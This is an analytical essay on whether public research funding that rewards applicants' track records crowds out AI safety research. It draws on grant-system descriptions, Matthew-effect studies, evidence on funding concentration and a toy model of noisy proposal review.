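# Does public funding that rewards demonstrated capacity crowd out AI safety research?

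## What the claim says and what would show it

Governments fund much of the world's scientific research, and they often give the money to people and organisations that have already shown they can deliver results. The claim is that this practice leaves too little money for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Safety work tends to succeed when nothing bad happens, so safety researchers have less to show funders than people who build more powerful systems.

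Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four causal links:

1. Reward: funders favour applicants with demonstrated capacity, meaning past results, staff, equipment or prototypes that a funder can inspect.
2. Visibility: people who do safety work have less demonstrated capacity to show than equally able people who do other AI research.
3. Selection: when the two groups compete for the same money, safety loses.
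4. Compounding: the losers have even less to show next time, so they lose again. This would be a case of the Matthew effect, the tendency of early success to bring later success beyond what merit explains.

"Capability-following funding" is a descriptive label for public funding that favours demonstrated capacity. It is not a standard term among economists or funders.

Any step in the claim could be false while the others are true. Funders might strongly favor a track record without harming safety research, if safety researchers have good track records. Or safety research might lose a little in every funding round without the loss building up, which would be a much smaller problem.

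### Two meanings of "capability"

In research funding, a capability is something the applicant has. The standard grant application of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has a section headed "Applicant and team capability to deliver". Assessors look there for relevant experience, the right balance of skills, and leadership, according to UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*. *From investment to outcomes* (Chaytor and Gottlieb, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for a whole country's research base: expertise, laboratories, computing, partnerships abroad, and research culture.

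In AI, a capability is something a system can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for the government. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the Chinese model's "overall capabilities" to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. This was a judgment about the model, not about Z.ai's fitness to receive a grant.

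"Capability" can mean a research group's proven ability to do its work or an AI system's ability to perform tasks. Funding that rewards demonstrated capacity rewards the first. A funder who cared only about records would choose a safety group with twenty years of publications and its own computing cluster over two recent graduates who want to train a bigger model, even if the safety group never made an AI system able to do anything new. The argument that public money favours capability, and so must pass over safety research because it is not capability research, switches from the first meaning to the second.

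So it helps to keep "demonstrated capacity" for applicants and "AI capabilities" for systems. Capabilities research is then research meant to make AI systems able to do more, whoever does it and however good their record. (The "capability" in "capability-following funding" is the applicant's.)

### How governments give out research money

The claim fits competitive project grants best, where assessors compare proposals and the funder pays for the ones it rates highest. These grants reward demonstrated capacity by design, but only as one criterion among several. UKRI's assessors also consider the importance of the idea, the soundness of the approach, the costs and the ethics, and they are supposed to judge experience by what is appropriate to the applicant's career stage. The University of Utah's *NSF Merit Review Criteria & Funding Priorities* lists similar questions that US National Science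 Foundation reviewers answer, including how well qualified the team is, whether it has adequate resources, and whether the ideas are creative and original. Such lists show that reviewers consider an applicant's record, but not how much weight it carries when a panel has to choose between proposals.

*Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), an August executive order published in the Federal Register, directs US agencies to spread discretionary grants widely instead of favouring "a select group of repeat players". It also directs them to include recipients likely to produce "immediately demonstrable results" alongside those with longer-term promise, and to attach clear benchmarks of success to awards. A young safety laboratory might benefit from the wider spread of grants but be disadvantaged by the benchmarks.

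Block grants go to whole institutions, and many funders calculate them from past performance. Research England (2026), the part of UKRI that funds English universities, is distributing £2,024 million of "quality-related" research funding in the academic year 2026–27. The largest part, £1,327 million, depends on the volume and quality of each university's research as measured by the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment. As UKRI's *QR funding and the REF* explains, expert panels judge each university's publications and other outputs, its impact outside academia and its research environment. The current results come from the 2021 exercise, so a safety group founded in 2022 cannot have contributed to its university's score.

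Some public funding formulas explicitly give more to universities that have already received more. Research England distributes about £90 million of capital funding in proportion to universities' earlier quality-related grants and their research income from certain other sources, and another £85 million in proportion to their income from the research councils. It gave no formula funding to any new institution for 2026–27.

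This is about as pure an example of capability-following funding as exists. But the money goes to a university rather than a topic, and the formula has no entry for AI safety. The formula can lower spending on safety only indirectly, if universities with strong records do less safety work than the others or if they divide the money among their departments by similar rules.

Mission programmes start from a goal. Britain's R&D Missions Programme, for instance, funds challenges related to the government's five national missions, as Chaytor and Gottlieb describe. Choosing the goal is political, and officials usually consider demonstrated capacity afterwards, when they pick who will do the work.

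That order matters a great deal for the claim. The British AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs a fund named the Alignment Project for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In *How to apply*, AISI asks teams to demonstrate "expertise, experience, and track record", so the fund does reward demonstrated capacity. But only safety proposals are eligible. The rule can therefore affect which safety team wins, but it cannot move money from safety to capabilities research. A decision to stop the programme could still hurt safety research. When AISI announced its first grants, it promised another round for the summer. In a later notice, *The Alignment Project*, it said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

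Governments also fund their own institutes directly. AISI and CAISI are part of government departments, and ministers, officials and legislators decide their budgets. A good record may help an institute get funding, but nobody scores it against rival applicants, so this kind of funding isn't designed to reward demonstrated capacity.

Public funding can also buy computing power. *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (Watney, 2023) urged the US Congress to support a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing that only large companies could otherwise get. Buying the machines doesn't reward any applicant's record, but allocating time on them may, if officials run the allocation like a grant competition. The machines are also hard to classify, since the same processors can serve both safety and capabilities projects.

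### What counts as safety work

Safety work includes safety research, evaluation and oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes technical safety research as research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". One example is Scientist AI, a project of the non-profit LawZero that won an Alignment Project grant. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, one component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that their reasoning stays open to inspection.

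Evaluation means testing an AI system for dangerous abilities, flaws or unwanted behaviour. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 is typical. Z.ai released the model for anyone to download in June 2026. Three weeks later, CAISI reported that it was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, and that its safeguards and security were mixed. AISI and CAISI also test models together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company.

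Oversight covers standards, monitoring, auditing and regulatory capacity. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has published key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of what it now calls "Super Intelligence". Such a document sets out what an organisation should have ready when something goes wrong, but does not change the model itself.

The line between safety research and capabilities research is blurred in places, and this affects every figure for safety spending. Another project that AISI funded, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns the optimisers that train AI models. The researchers aim to make training more predictable, so that developers can steer models towards safer outcomes, and will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. The grant could reasonably count as spending on either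 safety or capabilities.

### A small share, too little, and crowding out

People tend to conflate three complaints: that safety research gets a small share of funding, that it gets less than it should, and that other spending is the reason.

The safety share is safety work as a fraction of a stated total, here S/(S + C), where S is spending on safety work and C is spending on capabilities research. It falls whenever C grows by a larger factor than S. In an invented example, a government spends 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities research in one year, then 20 and 380 a few years later. Its safety share falls from 10% to 5% even though its safety spending doubles.

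Crowding out is a claim about cause. It means that spending on one thing makes spending on another lower than it would otherwise have been; crowding in means that it makes it higher. To test for either, one has to compare the 20 that the government did spend with what it would have spent on safety had C stayed at 90. Nobody observes that second number. The same accounts fit all of these cases:

| Safety spending if C had stayed at 90 | Actual safety spending, with C at 380 | Effect of the extra capabilities spending |
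|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | None |
| 30 | 20 | Crowding out of 10 |
| 12 | 20 | Crowding in of 8 |

In the top row, safety's share of funding is low and falling, but there is no crowding out. That could happen if separate committees set the two budgets and neither looked at the other's. In the middle row, crowding out occurs even though safety spending doubles, so someone looking only at the budget would miss it. Crowding out can also occur when safety's share is high. For example, a country that spends 40 on safety and 60 on capabilities research may have crowded out 15 if it would otherwise have spent 55 on safety.

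If a single closed pot of 100 pays for both safety and capabilities research, then S = 100 − C, and every extra pound for capabilities research is a pound less for safety. Most public budgets are less rigid, because money can come from elsewhere. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes a parallel point about AI companies' computing power. In its model, extra safety research can use computing that would have served customers or computing that would have gone to capabilities research, and the consequences depend on which it uses. When much safety progress happens without dedicated computing, for example, slowing capabilities research gives that progress more time, while extra computing for safety adds relatively little. A treasury can find money in many more places than a company can, so increasing funding for capabilities research need not reduce funding for safety.

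Underinvestment is a separate matter again. It means spending so little that one more pound would bring more than a pound of social benefit. Suppose that S = 20, which is a 5% share, and that the next pound spent on safety brings society 60/S pounds of benefit. That is £3, so the government is underinvesting and should raise S to 60. If the next pound instead brings only 10/S pounds, or 50p, the government is spending too much on safety, even though the share is still 5%.

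Several authors give reasons to suspect underinvestment, most often spillovers, which are benefits that reach people other than whoever paid for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that public grants are essential because spillovers and large upfront costs probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied. Watney told Congress that companies naturally put less time into understanding how their models reach decisions than into finding commercial uses for them. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the same kind of work as having limited short-term returns to any one company.

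These are good reasons to doubt that the market will pay for enough safety research, but they do not show that public spending on capabilities research is to blame. Nor do they settle what the safety share ought to be, since CSIS makes the spillover argument for AI research in general, including capabilities research. CSIS also holds that public research spending brings in private research spending instead of crowding it out. That may well be right, but it concerns public and private money, not C and S. Casper and colleagues state that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. That statement compares two amounts but does not show whether one caused the other.

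### What would count for and against each link

A written scoring rule or a budget table is weak evidence for any of this. Better evidence would come from comparing proposals of equal merit whose applicants have different track records, or similar agencies where only one increased its spending on capabilities research.

| Part of the claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
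| Reward | Among ideas that reviewers rate equally, those from applicants with stronger records win more often | Panels that cannot see the applicants' records choose much the same projects |
| Visibility | Safety researchers have thinner records than equally able colleagues, or reviewers mark equal records lower | Safety applicants' records match those of other AI researchers |
| Selection | In a shared competition, safety proposals win less often than equally good capabilities proposals, and the gap shrinks when reviewers cannot see records | Success rates are equal, or safety gets little because few people apply |
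| Compounding | Safety teams that narrowly miss a grant fall steadily behind narrow winners | Narrow losers find other money and catch up |
| Crowding out | Safety spending drops below its expected path after capabilities spending rises for unrelated reasons | Safety spending stays on that path or rises above it |

The Alignment Project's first round shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the grants on 20 February 2026. AISI had received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 after assessing team capability along with relevance, feasibility, innovation and actionability, and funded 60. The round included no capabilities proposals, so it provides no evidence about the selection link. It does count somewhat against a strong version of the visibility link, because the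 winners include established economists at Yale and MIT with long records in another field. But any newcomer who had a good idea and was rejected for a thin record would be among the more than 740 unsuccessful applications, not the winners.

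## How funding by track record concentrates research money

The compounding link is the claim that losing one grant makes a researcher more likely to lose the next. The best evidence on it comes from comparing researchers who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one. The two groups are about equally good, so if their careers later diverge, the grant is probably the reason.

### What a narrow win is worth

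Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main source of money for young scientists in the Netherlands. Recent PhDs compete for an early-career grant of €250,000, and later they can compete for a mid-career grant of up to €800,000. Every winner has a higher review score than every loser, so there is a sharp cut-off, and whether someone lands just above it or just below is close to luck. (Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity.)

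Among applicants ranked one or two places above the early-career cut-off, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those one or two places below it. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly, which suggests that the early grant, rather than ability, caused this roughly 2.5-fold difference.

The funding gap kept growing. Bol and colleagues added up what narrow winners and narrow losers won in four later Dutch and European competitions, excluding the first grant. On average, the winners were ahead by €40,000 after four years and by about €180,000 after eight, when their total was more than twice the losers'. The winners were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%).

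The winners do not appear to have earned this lead through better work in the meantime, since neither publications nor citations jump at the cut-off, before or after the competition. Bol and colleagues could not tell whether later reviewers treated the first grant as a mark of quality or the grant gave its holders time to write better proposals.

Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the narrow losers ever applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. This difference was not due to losers leaving academia or the country. Among applicants, about 25% of the losers succeeded, compared with 44% of the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. By this rough calculation, the losers' lower application rate explains around a third of the gap.

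British data support the same conclusion. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that early-career medical grants brought their winners more research income later but no general rise in academic output. Women were the exception, as their citations and influence did improve after they won.

### A much larger replication

The Dutch result comes from one scheme in one country. A much larger test led by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, covered 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Luxembourg, Austria and Britain.

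RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect'* correctly reported that early success strongly predicted later funding everywhere, but most of that link seems to reflect merit. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners won later funding, compared with 15% of the others. Among applicants close to the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. Only the second comparison bears on the Matthew effect, and its two-point gap is far smaller than the gap in the Netherlands. It is also uncertain, with about a 9% probability that the true difference runs the other way.

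The RoRI team also built a statistical model of all applicants, including those far from the cut-off, using citations and review scores to estimate each person's underlying quality. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a win and 29% after a loss. Earlier winners did not get better review scores than earlier losers of similar quality, and may have got slightly worse ones. So the Matthew effect in these programmes arose mainly because earlier winners were more likely to apply again, and hardly at all because reviewers favoured them.

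If that holds for AI safety, the field would lose people after each funding round even if reviewers treated safety researchers fairly. Funders could then easily fix part of the problem by telling rejected applicants how close they came to being funded. They rarely do this, though both Bol and colleagues and RoRI suggest it.

The replication also tested the idea, from *Early-career setback and future career impact*, that an early rejection can make scientists better. Among those who applied again, the narrow losers had written more highly cited papers between the two applications than the narrow winners had. But losers may be more likely to reapply if their work is going well, while winners reapply either way, so the comparison would be between the best of the losers and a broad group of winners. When the RoRI team counted everyone, including those who never reapplied, the two groups' citations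 after the first application were about the same. There is therefore little reason to expect rejection to improve scientists enough to make up for the disadvantage it causes.

The journal eLife published its reviewers' comments with the study. One reviewer called the evidence that the Matthew effect generalises very strong, but read the supplementary results as showing the setback effect at only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. Another asked why the team had not followed applicants from one funder to another. This is a serious concern because a rejected applicant who found money elsewhere would look the same in the data as one who gave up, so the study might overstate the Matthew effect. The first reviewer also noted that the model leaves out the emergence of new scientific fields and funders' decisions to move towards them, which is a large omission for AI safety.

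### How much a grant changes

Losing a grant matters less if somebody else pays for the work. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) also compared applicants on either side of the cut-off, using applications from 1980 to 2000 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

A standard NIH research grant, worth $1.7 million on average, led to about one extra paper over the next five years. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers in that time, so the gain was around 7%. The estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of one paper to a gain of nearly three, but it rules out a large effect.

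Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that unsuccessful applicants found other funding. These applicants' papers were less likely than those of successful applicants to credit the NIH, but just as likely to credit at least one funder. The effect of one grant on one applicant is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the NIH's total funding fell.

Jacob and Lefgren also studied fellowships for scientists who had just finished a doctorate. The fellowships raised publications by about 20%, but they found no evidence that fellows received larger NIH funding six to ten years later as a result. A simpler estimate did suggest that fellows were more likely to win at least some later NIH money. The lack of evidence for larger funding fits poorly with the Dutch result. Perhaps unsuccessful applicants get more second chances in American biomedicine, which has many foundations and agencies, than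 in the Dutch system, where one scheme was the primary source of funding for young scientists.

For safety research, the number of other funders matters at least as much as how strict any one of them is. A researcher who is turned down may lose a year if they can apply to several other agencies and charities, but may have to change subject if they depend on a single public programme.

### Is concentration a bad use of money?

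Repeated success leaves a small number of researchers with most of the money. In Quebec between 1998 and 2012, about 20% of researchers held 80% of the grant money in health and in the social sciences, and 25% held 80% in the natural sciences and engineering (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*).

One study compared the grants of 12,720 researchers with their publications, using the formula Q = αK^β, where Q is output, K is money and α is a constant. If β is 1, doubling the money doubles the output, but if β is below 1, each extra dollar adds less output than the one before. For the number of papers in health, β was 0.25, so a researcher with twice the money published only about 19% more papers. The study found β below 1 in every field and on every measure.

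Removing outliers, such as researchers with huge grants and few papers, weakened the pattern considerably. In the natural sciences and engineering, β for the number of papers rose from 0.32 to 0.92, which is close to proportional. For highly cited papers in the same field, it reached 1.22, meaning that better-funded researchers produced more of these papers per dollar. This exception makes the study weaker evidence for spreading AI money thinly.

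Still, much of the money goes to outliers. The 20 best-funded researchers in the natural sciences and engineering received on average 40 times as much funding as their colleagues and published five times as much. Many were deans or heads of department who may have lent their names to applications while others did the research. Mongeon and colleagues don't claim that the money caused the differences in output.

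Most of the wider literature also finds diminishing returns. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers. Nineteen studies related grant size to scientific performance, and 17 of those found that returns levelled off, diminished or turned negative, or that size made no discernible difference. The other two found that more money was associated with better performance, but did not examine whether the gains tailed off at some point.

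The case for concentration is stronger than that tally suggests, because the studies mostly count papers and citations. Some experiments need a lot of equipment in one place. A hundred groups with a few processors each cannot run an experiment that needs a thousand at once. Large groups can also recruit and keep specialist staff, and secure funding lets them attempt riskier projects. Fewer grants mean less time spent reviewing proposals. If some scientists are much better than others, it also makes sense to give them more money. Aagaard and colleagues cite work by Hicks and Katz, who think funders dislike inequality and so spread money more evenly than differences in output would justify.

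Concentrating money on researchers with strong records can even help new subjects. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* reports that Japanese researchers in life science and medicine who had larger grants went on to produce more work on emerging topics, and that they tended to have excellent records already. The study doesn't show whether other researchers would have produced more with the same money, but it is evidence against the idea that funding established scientists must deprive young fields of support, since established scientists sometimes start those fields.

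Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, and that the best size varies by field and country. One study in their review found that output per laboratory fell above about $750,000 in funding, while another found diminishing returns only above about $4.5 million. They think most countries concentrate funding too much. They deliberately left out research on how money is concentrated among disciplines. Their conclusion supports giving smaller grants to more people, but those people might all work on the same subject.

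### A model of reinforcement between fields

The claim about AI safety holds only if funding by track record affects research fields the way it affects individual researchers. The following small model uses invented numbers to illustrate what that would require.

Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget between safety and all other AI research. Each field's money is proportional to its past record raised to a power g. Suppose also that money turns into record in proportion, so that a field with 5% of this round's money has 5% of the record in the next round. If safety's current share is s, its next share is

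s^g / (s^g + (1 − s)^g).

The exponent g is the strength with which funding follows the record. If g is 1, a field with twice the record gets twice the money. If g is 1.2, it gets about 2.3 times the money, and if g is 0.8, about 1.7 times. Starting from a 5% share, safety fares as follows:

| g | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 8.7% | 13.2% | 18.1% |
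| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

When g is exactly 1, the funder rewards only the past record, and safety's share stays small but constant. Track-record funding crowds out safety over time only if g is above 1, which means the funder exaggerates the differences it sees. When g is below 1, the smaller field catches up, even though the funder still gives more money to the field with the better record.

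A few changes to the assumptions matter too. If money has diminishing returns for a whole field, the larger field gets less record for each pound, and this works against the spiral. With g at 1.2, suppose that a field's record grows as its money to the power 0.8. The two exponents multiply to 0.96, and safety's share creeps up from 5% to 5.6%. (The Quebec figures cannot fill in this number, because they compare researchers and not fields.)

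A growing total budget could also leave safety with more money despite its smaller share.

In this model, a field with no record never gets any funding if g is above zero. Real fields escape this because researchers bring their records from other fields. An economist or a cryptographer who moves into AI safety arrives with twenty years of publications, which is roughly what the economists among the Alignment Project's winners did. How much a thin record hurts a young field therefore depends a lot on whether reviewers credit work done in other subjects.

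### From people to topics

The Matthew effect among people does not show that g is above 1 for topics. If applicants who narrowly miss out on funding are equally likely to fall behind in safety and in other AI research, money moves from losers to winners within each field, but each field's share stays the same.

If one field wins fewer early grants, the Matthew effect could still carry that disadvantage forward. Suppose two fields each have 100 equally able young researchers, and 40 win an early grant in the first field but only 20 in the second, which therefore has 33% of the winners. In the Dutch data, 26% of early winners and 10% of early losers go on to win a mid-career grant. Those figures strictly hold only near the cut-off, but if they applied to everyone, the first field would get 16.4 mid-career grants and the second 13.2, or 45% of the total. Without any Matthew effect, the second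 field would get 50%. With RoRI's figures of 20% and 18%, it would get 49.5%.

So even the large Dutch effect only makes an early disadvantage fade more slowly, which in the model means that g is well below 1. A field could still lose in every round if reviewers marked its proposals down every time, but the cause would then be the selection link, and fixing that link would undo most of the damage. A disadvantage between fields would compound only if something else magnified it, for example if a funder supported only subjects that already had a critical mass of strong groups, or if doctoral students chose their subjects by where the grants were.

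There is some evidence on how positions change over time, at least for institutions. Germany's Excellence Initiative gave extra money to universities that won a national competition. According to earlier studies described in *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"*, most of the winners already held leading or average positions, and very few of the universities that produced highly cited research moved up or down the ranking. A stable ranking is what we would expect if g is near 1, although the gaps between universities can change without changing the ranking.

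Direct evidence on topics is scarcer. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) provides the most useful evidence. It examined why Black scientists won NIH grants less often than white scientists, using software to sort 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 into 150 topics by similarity of wording.

The share of applications funded varied widely by topic, from 7.5% for ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for smell. The average was 16.3%, and 56 of the 150 topics differed significantly from it. Black scientists more often proposed research on communities and populations, which tended to be funded less often. Choice of topic explained over 20% of the funding gap even after Hoppe and colleagues allowed for applicants' prior achievements. They thought widely shared views about which science is valuable might explain the differences.

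That would be a troubling precedent for AI safety, because researchers with equal records would have unequal chances depending on their subject. But Lauer, who had been one of Hoppe's co-authors, reanalysed the data with Doyle and other colleagues in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (2021), and they reached a different explanation.

NIH applicants compete within one of 24 grant-giving institutes and centres, each of which has its own budget and receives the applications that fit its mission. Among first-time applications, the National Eye Institute funded 15.5% and the National Cancer Institute 6.6%. A cancer proposal could therefore have a much lower chance of funding than an eye proposal with the same score.

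Proposals on the topics that Black scientists most often chose were less likely to be funded because they went more often to institutes that funded a smaller fraction of their applications. Once Lauer and colleagues allowed for each institute's award rate, the topics' disadvantage disappeared. Reviewers scored these proposals about as well as others and were, if anything, slightly more likely to put them forward for discussion. Lauer and colleagues also found no relation between the number of discussed applications on a topic and its average review score, so small topics did not do worse with reviewers because of their size.

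The correlation between a topic's actual award rate and the rate predicted from its institutes alone was 0.62, so more than half of the variation among topics had other causes, including chance. Reviewers' judgments also mattered, since better scores still improved an applicant's chances.

The reanalysis suggests that a topic can do badly at the NIH because of budgets rather than review panels, when its institute has too little money for the applications it attracts. An AI safety proposal sent to a crowded computer science programme could fail for the same reason, even if reviewers ignored track records completely.

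The NIH results may not apply well to a young field like AI safety. They cover topics that averaged about a thousand applications each, at an agency with established review panels for most of medicine. They also pool five years of data, so they show which topics did badly but not whether those topics later shrank. Even with equal award rates, AI safety would receive little money if few safety researchers applied.

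A young field may also have no review panel of its own. Hoppe and colleagues found that NIH proposals on a single topic could go to as many as 49 review groups. In an established subject, most of those groups will include someone who knows the work. Safety researchers may more often get reviewers from neighbouring subjects, who have to judge both the idea and the applicant's record without expertise in the field.

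## Why safety work can score worse than it deserves

A team that makes an AI model better at something can usually prove it. If the model's score on a test of 1,000 questions rises from 60% to 70%, the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a funder can be confident that the team achieved something.

A safety team might halve the yearly chance of a serious accident at an AI company, from 2% to 1%. That may be worth far more than ten points on a test. But the company's chance of getting through a decade without such an accident would be 82% without the team and 90% with it, so ten years without one are hardly any evidence that the work succeeded.

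This is the reasoning behind the visibility link, the claim that safety researchers have less demonstrated capacity than equally able colleagues. Whether funders therefore support fewer safety researchers depends largely on how selective the funders are.

### A model of noisy selection

Suppose a funder receives equal numbers of proposals for capabilities research and safety work. In both groups, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so safety work has as many excellent proposals, and as many bad ones, as capabilities research does.

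Reviewers can't see true quality. They give each proposal a score, which equals its true quality plus a random error. The errors average zero in both piles, so nobody is marking safety down. But capabilities proposals are easier to judge, and their errors have a variance of only 1/3, compared with 3 for safety proposals. (These numbers are invented.)

A careful funder won't take a noisy score at face value, because a very high one probably owes something to luck. With normal distributions, the best estimate is

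expected quality = score ÷ (1 + error variance).

The funder therefore multiplies capabilities scores by 3/4 and safety scores by 1/4, so a score of 2 gives an expected quality of 1.5 for a capabilities proposal but only 0.5 for a safety proposal.

If the funder supports every proposal whose expected quality is above 1, a capabilities proposal needs a score of 1.33 to pass and a safety proposal needs 4. Safety scores are more spread out, but this only partly offsets the higher threshold. After the discount, expected quality has a standard deviation of 0.87 among capabilities proposals and 0.5 among safety proposals. The bar is therefore 1.15 standard deviations above the average for capabilities and 2 above it for safety, so 12.4% of capabilities proposals pass but only 2.3% of safety proposals do. Safety gets about 15% of the awards despite having half of the good ideas.

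Lowering the bar changes the picture:

| Bar for expected quality | Capabilities proposals that pass | Safety proposals that pass | Both piles together | Safety's share of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.2% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 3% |
| 1 | 12.4% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 28.2% | 15.9% | 22.0% | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 71.8% | 84.1% | 78.0% | 54% |

When a funder knows little about a proposal, its best guess is that the proposal is about average, which is not good enough when the bar for funding is high. Safety proposals can therefore be at a disadvantage even if the funder has no bias against safety. This disadvantage disappears once the funder supports half of the proposals it receives.

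Research funders rarely fund that large a share of applications. AISI's Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of its applications, and the NIH funded about 16% of those that Hoppe and colleagues studied. If safety and capabilities proposals competed with each other for grants as scarce as the Alignment Project's, a gap in noise this large would deprive safety proposals of most of their awards.

Budget cuts would also eliminate a larger share of safety awards than of capabilities awards. If the funder has to raise its bar from 0.5 to 1, capabilities research loses 56% of its awards and safety research loses 86%. An observer might blame capabilities research for taking the money, even though the funder had raised the bar for both.

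Checking how the funded projects turned out wouldn't reveal the problem. With the bar at 1, funded capabilities proposals have an average true quality of 1.43, compared with 1.19 for funded safety proposals, so an auditor would probably conclude that the funder had been too lenient with safety proposals.

### Where the model could go wrong

The idea comes from the economics of discrimination. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) traces it to Phelps, who used it to explain why employers might pay two racial groups differently even if the groups were equally able.

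The result depends on the funder discounting noisy scores. If the funder ranks proposals by raw score instead, capabilities proposals are at a disadvantage. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows that this happens to the group with the less noisy scores whenever the selector takes fewer than half of the candidates. In the example above, 15.9% of safety proposals have a raw score above 2, many of them only through luck, compared with 4.2% of capabilities proposals.

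Real review panels probably fall somewhere in between. A panel that averages its members' scores and funds the highest-scoring proposals is using raw scores. But reviewers may already have applied the discount by giving 6 out of 10 to an idea they found exciting but couldn't assess.

In the simple model, candidates who are harder to judge can lose out, but Emelianov and colleagues found that this can reverse when candidates choose how much effort to put in. When the prize is large and effort is equally burdensome for everyone, the hard-to-judge candidates work harder on average, and the easy-to-judge group ends up under-represented. When effort is more burdensome for one group, that group loses out, regardless of which group is harder to judge. With small prizes and a selective funder, the hard-to-judge group still loses out.

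When safety groups apply for large AI grants, the cost of preparing a good proposal may matter more than how well reviewers can judge it. A safety group without its own computing cluster may struggle to produce the preliminary results that a capabilities group can generate in a week. If so, giving the safety group some computing time could do more good than training the reviewers.

Adding reviewers helps if the noise comes from their disagreements. Averaging nine independent reviews cuts the error variance from 3 to 1/3, the same as for capabilities proposals in the example. But adding reviewers can't remove uncertainty they all share, such as whether a method that works on today's models will still work on much stronger ones.

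### What reviewers do with new ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence on how noisy real reviews are, from an experiment run within a grant competition at an American medical school. The competition received 150 proposals on endocrine disease. The organisers recruited 142 researchers and gave each of them 15 randomly chosen proposals, with the applicants' names removed, to score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores.

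Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. If that 26% reflects quality, the remaining 74% implies an error variance of 2.8 for a single reviewer on the scale of the model above, so an error variance of 3 isn't absurd. But the experiment used ordinary medical proposals, so it can't show whether scores for safety proposals are noisier than scores for capabilities proposals. If they are equally noisy, safety has no special disadvantage.

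Boudreau and colleagues also found a penalty for novelty that noise can't explain. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its medical keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. Using the 689 scores for which they had enough background information on the applicants, they estimated with a straight-line fit that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower out of 10 than the least novel. But a little novelty raised scores, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for the penalty.

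Novel proposals scored lower on average, whereas random errors by reviewers would only have made their scores more spread out. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas that don't fit what they already know. They adjusted for the applicants' publications and citations and for features of the proposal, but they admit they can't rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

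The reviewers didn't know who the applicants were, so track records can't explain the penalty. If the penalty applies to safety proposals, hiding applicants' names won't remove it.

However, researchers in the experiment who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had, and scores rose steadily the further a reviewer's expertise was from the proposal. Experts seem to notice more flaws. A safety proposal might therefore score higher with reviewers who know little about safety than with specialists, even if those scores are less accurate.

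It is also unclear whether safety proposals are more novel than capabilities proposals. A safety proposal to run an established test on a newly released model isn't novel in this sense, while a capabilities proposal to build an entirely new kind of AI system would be. A penalty on novelty hurts novel proposals in both fields, so it reduces safety's share of funding only if a larger proportion of safety proposals are novel.

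### Does novelty pay off?

Reviewers would be right to mark down highly novel research if it were usually bad. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) tested whether it is, using 773,311 research articles from 2001 across all scientific fields. It treated an article as novel if it cited pairs of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects. About 89% of articles had no new pairs. The "highly novel" articles were the top 1% in their field.

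Over 14 years, highly novel articles had 40% higher odds than non-novel ones of being among the 1% most cited in their field. They also had 17% higher odds of landing in the bottom tenth instead of the middle, but on average they received 12% more citations.

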